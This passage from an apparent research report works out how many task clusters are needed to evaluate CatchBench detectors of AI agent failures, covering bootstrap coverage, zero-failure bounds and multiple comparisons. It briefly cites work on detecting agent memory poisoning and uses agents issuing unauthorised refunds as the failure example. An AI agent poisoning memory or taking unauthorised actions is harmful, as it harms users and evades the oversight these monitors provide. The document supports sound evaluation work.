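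Some organisations fall between the two cases because their population of tasks is finite. If a company has 500 recurring workflows and tests a random 165 of them, it has tested about a third of the population. The part of the standard error that comes from the choice of tasks is then about 18 percent smaller than for an unlimited population. If the company tests all 500, that part disappears and only the random variation between attempts at the same task remains.

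### Writing 245 comparable tasks

CatchBench is meant to measure performance beyond its present tasks, and reaching the projected 410 clusters would require 245 new ones. At 4.6 hours each, they would take about 1,130 hours, or 28 weeks of full-time work for one person. The 980 new runs would cost about $430 at Ndzomga's median price. Both estimates are rough because MCP-Atlas tasks differ from tau-bench tasks and the cost of a run varies widely between models.

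Some fields could not supply that many tasks with reasonable effort. FrontierPhysics accepted 56 of the 182 tasks that physicists submitted, so at the same rate 245 new tasks would need about 800 submissions. Each task had to come from a real project that involved at least two weeks of research, and contributors reported an average of about 270 days. The 56 tasks also came from only 42 researchers. Tasks by the same person may share a method or a way of judging answers, so even separate tasks may not be independent in that benchmark.

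BC-Bench can add tasks as developers fix more bugs, and it has grown from 55 tasks to 101. But all of them come from two Microsoft repositories, and Sun and Hansen know of no actively maintained public AL repository outside Microsoft that has a comprehensive test suite. If the repository is the right unit, BC-Bench has two clusters and is unlikely to gain more.

New tasks must also resemble the old ones. Suppose an agent passes 75 percent of the original 165 tasks but only 70 percent of the 245 new ones, which are slightly harder. The combined score is then about 72 percent, and the 3-point drop comes from the harder tasks rather than from sampling error.

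A change in the mix of domains has a similar effect. Airline tasks make up 30 percent of the tau-bench sample. If all 245 new tasks were retail tasks, that share would fall to 12 percent. For an agent that scores 10 points lower on airline tasks, the overall pass rate would rise by about 1.8 points even if the agent had not improved. The evaluator could correct this by giving each domain its original weight, but the airline estimate would still rest on 50 tasks. If results vary equally in the two domains, the reweighted 410 tasks would give about as precise an estimate as 314 tasks in the original proportions.

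How evaluators choose tasks can also change the score. Ndzomga recommends testing new agents only on tasks that 30 to 70 percent of earlier agents passed. Across the benchmarks in that study, this cuts the number of tasks by 44 to 70 percent and largely preserves the ranking of agents. That makes it useful for a leaderboard but unsuitable for comparing an agent with a fixed pass threshold, because the pass rate on tasks of middling difficulty doesn't estimate the pass rate across the full range.

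If companies have retired any of the four agent models before the 245 new tasks are ready, substitutes would change the runs that the detectors have to judge. Ndzomga used subsets of tasks to predict agents' full scores, including for agents with an unfamiliar scaffold (the software that manages a model's tools, memory and retries). The predictions explained 90 percent of the variation in scores in the easiest test but only 65 percent when the scaffold was new, while the correlation between predicted and actual rankings stayed at 0.90 or above. This is only indirect evidence about CatchBench, but it suggests that absolute scores are less stable than rankings, and the pass threshold applies to absolute scores.

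The best protection is to have the same people write the new tasks under the same instructions and checks. Outsiders often can't do this. Bandi and colleagues, for example, publish a summary of their authoring rules but keep the full manual private. An evaluator can also run the same agents on both batches and compare the scores. With 165 old tasks, 245 new ones and the assumptions of the 75 percent example, the interval for the difference extends nearly 7 points on either side, so this comparison would catch a badly mismatched batch but could easily miss the 5-point difference in difficulty described above.

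## Whether the interval narrows and covers as assumed

Even if the 245 new tasks match the old ones, the projected count depends on two statistical assumptions. The first is that the standard error falls at a known rate as the evaluator adds clusters. The second is that the interval has 95 percent coverage, meaning that it would contain the true score in 95 percent of repeated studies.

### How fast the standard error falls

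Zhao and colleagues checked the rate for four of their twenty tau-bench scores: "full" and "auditable" on complete runs, and "size" and ECOD after a quarter of each run. For each score, they took these steps:

1. They chose seven sample sizes: 40, 60, 80, 100, 120, 140 and 165 task clusters.
2. At each size, they drew twenty subsamples from the 165 tasks, keeping the original proportions of airline and retail tasks.
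3. They ran a clustered bootstrap with 2,000 draws inside each subsample and recorded the standard deviation.
4. They averaged the logarithms of the twenty standard deviations at each size.
5. They fitted a straight line to the seven averages, plotted against the logarithm of the number of clusters.

The slope of the line is the exponent that links the standard error to the number of clusters. Under the square-root rule it is −0.5.

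| Score | Fitted exponent | 95% interval | Count in closed form | Count with measured scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full, complete run | −0.497 | −0.512 to −0.483 | 408 | 410 |
| Auditable, complete run | −0.474 | −0.493 to −0.454 | 412 | 434 |
| Size, 25% of run | −0.489 | −0.513 to −0.465 | 104 | 103 |
| ECOD, 25% of run | −0.459 | −0.483 to −0.436 | 23 | 19 |

The intervals for "auditable" and ECOD exclude −0.5, so for these two scores the standard error seems to fall more slowly than the square-root rule predicts. The difference is small. Doubling the number of clusters multiplies the standard error by 0.71 under the square-root rule and by 0.73 at ECOD's rate.

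If the standard error falls more slowly with the number of clusters than assumed, projected counts above the existing 165 clusters should be higher and those below should be lower, with larger changes farther from 165. If the standard error for "full" fell as slowly as ECOD's, its projected count would rise only from 408 to about 440, but the number of new clusters needed for 80 percent assurance would rise from 4,130 to about 5,500.

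Zhao and colleagues planned to report one pooled exponent if the four exponents agreed. Before fitting the lines, they decided that agreement required every pair of intervals to overlap and Cochran's Q to be non-significant. Cochran's Q tests whether several estimates differ by more than their own errors would explain. Every pair overlapped, but Q was 14.90 (p = 0.0019), so they reported no pooled value.

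That p-value probably exaggerates the disagreement, because the larger subsamples share most of their tasks. Any two subsamples of 140 have at least 115 tasks in common, and at 165 all twenty subsamples are identical. The averages therefore vary less than they would with fresh tasks, which makes the errors on the exponents too small and Q too large. Zhao and colleagues give this as a reason to consider the disagreement mild, though they kept to their rule.

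The bootstrap could also make the interval appear to narrow more slowly than it does, because redrawing from a small set of tasks slightly understates the variance. For a plain average over tasks from two domains, the bootstrap variance is on average 1 − 2/N times the correct value, which is 5 percent too small at 40 clusters and about 1 percent too small at 165. This bias alone would change a true exponent of −0.5 to a fitted one of about −0.486. ROC-AUC isn't a plain average, so that figure is only a guide, but a bias of this size would explain about half of the departure from −0.5 for "auditable". The closed-form count of 412 may therefore be as good an estimate as 434.

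For the other sixteen scores, the published count is the largest that any of the four exponents gives. All sixteen counts are below 165, so the largest comes from the steepest exponent, −0.497, and is almost identical to the closed form's count. With the shallowest exponent, ECOD's count halfway through the run would be 23 instead of 27.

Standard errors can also fall faster than the inverse square root of the number of clusters. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, drew sets of 100 school mathematics problems from a pool in which many problems share a template. Spreading the 100 problems over 100 templates instead of 10 cut the standard deviation of the score across repeated draws from 9.24 to 2.65 points. The standard deviation therefore scaled with the number of templates to the power of about −0.54, whereas the textbook formula for an unlimited pool implies about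 −0.44. The pool had only 250 templates and the target was the score on that pool, so drawing 100 of them left much less random variation than drawing 100 from an unlimited pool would.

An evaluator who applied an exponent from an experiment like this to a wider population would plan for too few clusters. The CatchBench check avoids this because it measures the bootstrap standard deviation inside each subsample, and the bootstrap treats the tasks as draws from an unlimited population.

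### What the symmetric formula leaves out

CatchBench's percentile intervals extend slightly further below the estimate than above it, which affects the closest of the eighteen conclusive results, "full" after three quarters of the run. A symmetric interval for that result would end almost exactly at the pass threshold, which gives the count of 163. Projecting from the upper side of the percentile interval instead gives about 148.

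It is unclear whether the upper side should be the shorter one, because another standard method, the basic bootstrap, swaps the two sides. If resampled scores tend to fall further below the observed score than above it, the observed score probably tends to fall further below the true score too, so the true score could be further above it. For "full" on complete runs, the projected count is about 390 with the percentile method, 408 with the symmetric formula, and about 445 with the basic method. The asymmetry also matters less in larger samples, because its effect on the ends of the interval shrinks roughly as one over the number of clusters, while the width shrinks only as one over the square root of that number.

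The standard error is itself an estimate. If the clusters' contributions to the score are roughly normal, its typical relative error is 1/√(2(N − 1)), or about 5.5 percent with 165 clusters. The relative error in the projected count is twice that, about 11 percent, or some 45 clusters for "full". This is twice the difference that the fitted exponent made for "auditable". With a pilot of 40 clusters, the error in the count would be about 23 percent.

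The intervals also leave out the variation from retraining the detectors. Results on SWE-Gym give some indication of its size. Zhao and colleagues trained "full" there with five random seeds, and its scores had a standard deviation of 0.005. The scores of four graph-based detectors that learn without outcomes varied far more, with standard deviations between 0.09 and 0.16 over twenty seeds, several times the sampling error on that collection.

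Adding test tasks does not average out the variation from retraining. If retraining "full" adds a fixed standard deviation of 0.005 to its tau-bench score, however many tasks are in the test, the projected count rises from 408 to about 440. With 0.010 it rises to about 590, and with more than 0.018 no number of tasks would be enough. Assuming a fixed amount is pessimistic, because a larger training set would probably make the detector more stable. But an evaluator who wants to judge the training method, rather than one trained detector, has to measure this variation by retraining.

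### Coverage with few clusters

The factor of 1.96 is correct when the standard error is known. When the standard error is estimated from the data, it is sometimes too small by chance, and the interval then misses the true score more often. Even with normal data, an interval of ±1.96 estimated standard errors covers the true score about 94.8 percent of the time with 165 clusters, 94.3 percent with 40, 91.8 percent with 10 and 87.8 percent with 5. Taking the factor from the t-distribution, which allows for this error, restores 95 percent coverage. That factor is 2.02 for 40 clusters and 2.78 for 5.

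Coverage is often worse for pass-or-fail results, which are not normally distributed. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) simulated benchmarks of 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions, with true pass rates spread evenly between 0 and 1. At 100 independent questions, the usual 95 percent interval, which relies on the central limit theorem (CLT) for its normal approximation, covered the true pass rate only 92.5 percent of the time. Bootstrap intervals also fell short of 95 percent.

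Bowyer and colleagues note that 92.5 percent coverage corresponds to a factor of 1.78 instead of 1.96. Widening the interval enough to restore 95 percent coverage would raise the projected number of tasks by about a fifth. The average coverage includes agents that nearly always pass or nearly always fail, for which the normal approximation is worst, so the increase should be smaller for an agent near a 70 percent threshold.

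Bowyer and colleagues also simulated questions in related groups. In small samples, only a Bayesian model that included the groups had the right coverage; the ordinary interval and Miller's clustered version did not. The bootstrap intervals were again too narrow for F1, which, like ROC-AUC, isn't a simple average. They don't dispute that normal intervals work when their assumptions hold, and they decline to name a sample size above which the intervals become safe. They argue that the alternatives are nearly as easy to compute and no worse in large samples.

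A test with tau-bench tasks comes closer to the CatchBench setting. In *Selection-Aware Stress Testing for Interactive Agents*, Xu, Sun and colleagues (2026) compared ways of organising an agent's work and had 40 tasks left to confirm ten planned claims, each with a one-sided confidence bound. They simulated studies of this size under four settings with no real effect and counted how often all ten bounds held at once, which should happen 95 percent of the time.

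| Method | All ten bounds held |
|---|---|
| Gaussian bootstrap | 90.55–93.50% |
| The same joint bound, scaled by a t-distribution | 93.75–95.20% |
| Bonferroni t | 96.40–97.55% |

The Gaussian bootstrap multiplies each cluster's contribution by a random normal number instead of redrawing clusters. Its error rate reached 9.45 percent, nearly twice the intended 5. Scaling by the t-distribution removed most of the excess error, which suggests that errors in the estimated standard errors caused much of it. The Bonferroni t rule divides the 5 percent error equally among the ten claims and also uses the t-distribution, which puts each bound 2.71 standard errors from the estimate. This rule was too cautious in all four settings. Xu and colleagues describe it as a safeguard that they tested but that their theorem does not cover.

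A single interval from 40 tau-bench tasks should come closer to 95 percent than these percentages do, because it has only one chance to miss. The percentages apply to an evaluator who wants ten claims to be true at once. That caution reduces power. In one of the simulations, with 200 clusters and a true difference of ten points, the Bonferroni t rule detected the difference 40 percent of the time and the Gaussian bootstrap 48 percent.

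The clustered bootstrap can fail badly with fewer than about twenty clusters. Qiu measured its coverage on sets of 100 mathematics problems and on sets of 40 programming tasks from SWE-bench Verified, whose tasks come from 12 software repositories.

| Problems or tasks | Clusters | Coverage of the 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 100 mathematics problems | 50 templates | 97% |
| | 20 templates | 93% |
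| | 10 templates | 85% |
| 40 programming tasks | 8 repositories | 91% |
| | 4 repositories | 82% |
| | 2 repositories | 53% |
| | 1 repository | 0% |

Ten templates do worse than normal theory predicts partly because Qiu spread them over three difficulty levels, which left the bootstrap only three or four templates to redraw at each level. For the programming results, Qiu gave every eligible repository the same chance of selection, whatever its size, which lowered the average score by 3 to 4 points relative to the full benchmark.

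With one repository, every resample is that same repository, so the interval has no width. The count of 1 for "dep-span" after a quarter of the run is therefore not credible. The formula gives 165 × (1.96 × 0.002/0.197)², or about 0.07 of a cluster, which rounds up to 1. A study with one task could not include both airline and retail customers. If all four attempts at that task failed, the ROC-AUC would be undefined because there would be no successful run to rank them against.

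An evaluator with only a few clusters can take the variance between clusters from earlier results. Qiu estimated the intracluster correlation from other data and widened the ordinary interval by a factor of the square root of the design effect. For the success rate of single attempts, this raised coverage to between 93 and 98 percent on the mathematics problems and to 94 or 95 percent on the programming tasks, even with one repository.

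On SWE-bench Verified, public results from three earlier agents were nearly as good for this purpose as results from ten. When the score was the chance that at least one of 16 attempts succeeds, the widened interval contained the true score only 76 percent of the time with ten templates. The method also assumes that the new agent has roughly the same correlation as the earlier ones, but the correlation varied considerably from agent to agent.

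### No failures against a bar of 20 percent

The normal formula doesn't work when an agent never fails. Suppose a company requires that an agent issue unauthorised refunds on fewer than 20 percent of tasks, and the agent issues none. The observed rate is zero, so the estimated standard error is zero, and so is the projected number of clusters. Resampling the observed tasks doesn't help, because every resample also contains no failures.

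The Wilson interval avoids this by calculating the standard error at each possible true rate instead of at the observed rate. It keeps every rate from which the observed result is less than 1.96 standard errors away. With no failures in N clusters, its upper end is

1.96² / (N + 1.96²)

This is 20.4 percent for 15 clusters and 19.4 percent for 16, so the company needs 16.

The exact interval, also called Clopper–Pearson, uses the binomial distribution directly. Its upper end is the rate p at which a study would have a 2.5 percent chance of finding no failures:

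(1 − p)^N = 0.025

This gives 20.6 percent for 16 clusters and 19.5 percent for 17, so the exact interval needs 17. The table lists the number of clusters needed for other thresholds when there are no failures.

| Highest acceptable failure rate | Wilson | Exact, two-sided | Exact, one-sided |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 16 | 17 | 14 |
| 10% | 35 | 36 | 29 |
| 5% | 73 | 72 | 59 |
| 1% | 381 | 368 | 299 |

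Bowyer and colleagues prefer the Wilson interval because the exact interval is usually wider than it needs to be. But the exact interval covers the true rate at least 95 percent of the time, whatever that rate is, while the Wilson interval's coverage can fall below 95 percent at some rates. At a pass threshold of 20 percent, the exact interval requires one more cluster, which seems worth adding if the failure could do serious harm.

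N has to be the number of clusters here too. *Retrieval Observability Bounds on Provenance Detection for Agent Memory Poisoning* (Leong, 2026) applies the Wilson formula this way to two sets of runs with no counterexamples, against a preset limit of 10 percent. One set had 50 runs in 28 clusters and the other had 62 runs in 33 clusters. The upper bounds are 12.1 and 10.4 percent, so Leong reports that neither set met the limit. Using the number of runs as N would have given 7.1 and 5.8 percent, and both sets would have passed. When clusters contain several attempts, an evaluator can count a cluster as failed if any attempt in it fails. The resulting upper bound also holds for the failure rate per attempt, which cannot be higher than the share of clusters with at least one failure.

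Planning for zero failures is risky unless failures are very rare. An agent with a true failure rate of 5 percent has only a 42 percent chance of no failures in 17 clusters. With one failure, the exact interval needs 26 clusters to exclude a 20 percent failure rate. At least 80 percent power at that true rate of 5 percent requires 41 clusters, which allow up to three failures.

### Covering twenty scores at once

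CatchBench does not adjust its twenty tau-bench intervals for multiple comparisons. If their errors were independent, the chance that at least one interval missed its true score would be 64 percent. The actual chance is lower because all twenty scores come from the same tasks, so their errors tend to be correlated, but it is still above 5 percent. Checking many scores therefore raises the error rate much as checking one score repeatedly does.

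Under the Bonferroni method, each of the twenty intervals may miss only 0.25 percent of the time, so it extends 3.02 standard errors on each side instead of 1.96. The projected count grows with the square of that factor:

(3.02/1.96)² ≈ 2.4

| Intervals covered together | Standard errors on each side | Factor on each count | Count for "full" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.96 | 1.0 | 408 |
| 2 | 2.24 | 1.3 | 534 |
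| 5 | 2.58 | 1.7 | 705 |
| 10 | 2.81 | 2.1 | 837 |
| 20 | 3.02 | 2.4 | 971 |

The first few extra comparisons add the most to the number of clusters needed. At 80 percent power, twenty comparisons multiply that number by 1.9 instead of 2.4, because the allowance for power does not grow with the number of comparisons. "Full" would then need about 1,590 clusters instead of 834.

Applying the correction to the existing 165 clusters would make ten of the eighteen conclusive results inconclusive. A score stays conclusively below the threshold only if its original count was under about 70, which is true of eight of the twenty scores, four each for ECOD and "dep-span". The ten results that would become inconclusive belong to "size", "auditable" and "full". The Holm method, which relaxes the requirement after each success and never does worse than Bonferroni, leaves the same eight conclusive.

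The Bonferroni correction ignores the correlation between the scores, so it requires more clusters than necessary. A joint bootstrap that redraws the same tasks for all twenty scores could produce narrower intervals with the same overall coverage, although the results at 40 clusters show that coverage can be too low in small samples. The normal approximation is also less reliable at very high confidence levels, which depend on the far tails of the distribution. With 10,000 bootstrap draws, only about a dozen lie beyond each end of a 99.75 percent interval.

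Whether an evaluator needs the correction depends on the claim. Someone who chose one detector and one point in the run before seeing any scores is making one comparison and can use the uncorrected count. Someone who wants to list which of the twenty scores fall below the bar, with a 5 percent chance of any mistake in the list, needs the correction. A claim that all twenty are below the bar doesn't need it, because every interval has to exclude the bar, and if even one true score is at or above the bar, its interval usually won't. The number of clusters needed for that claim depends on the two unresolved scores, and under the uncorrected projection 434 would be enough if every score stayed the same.
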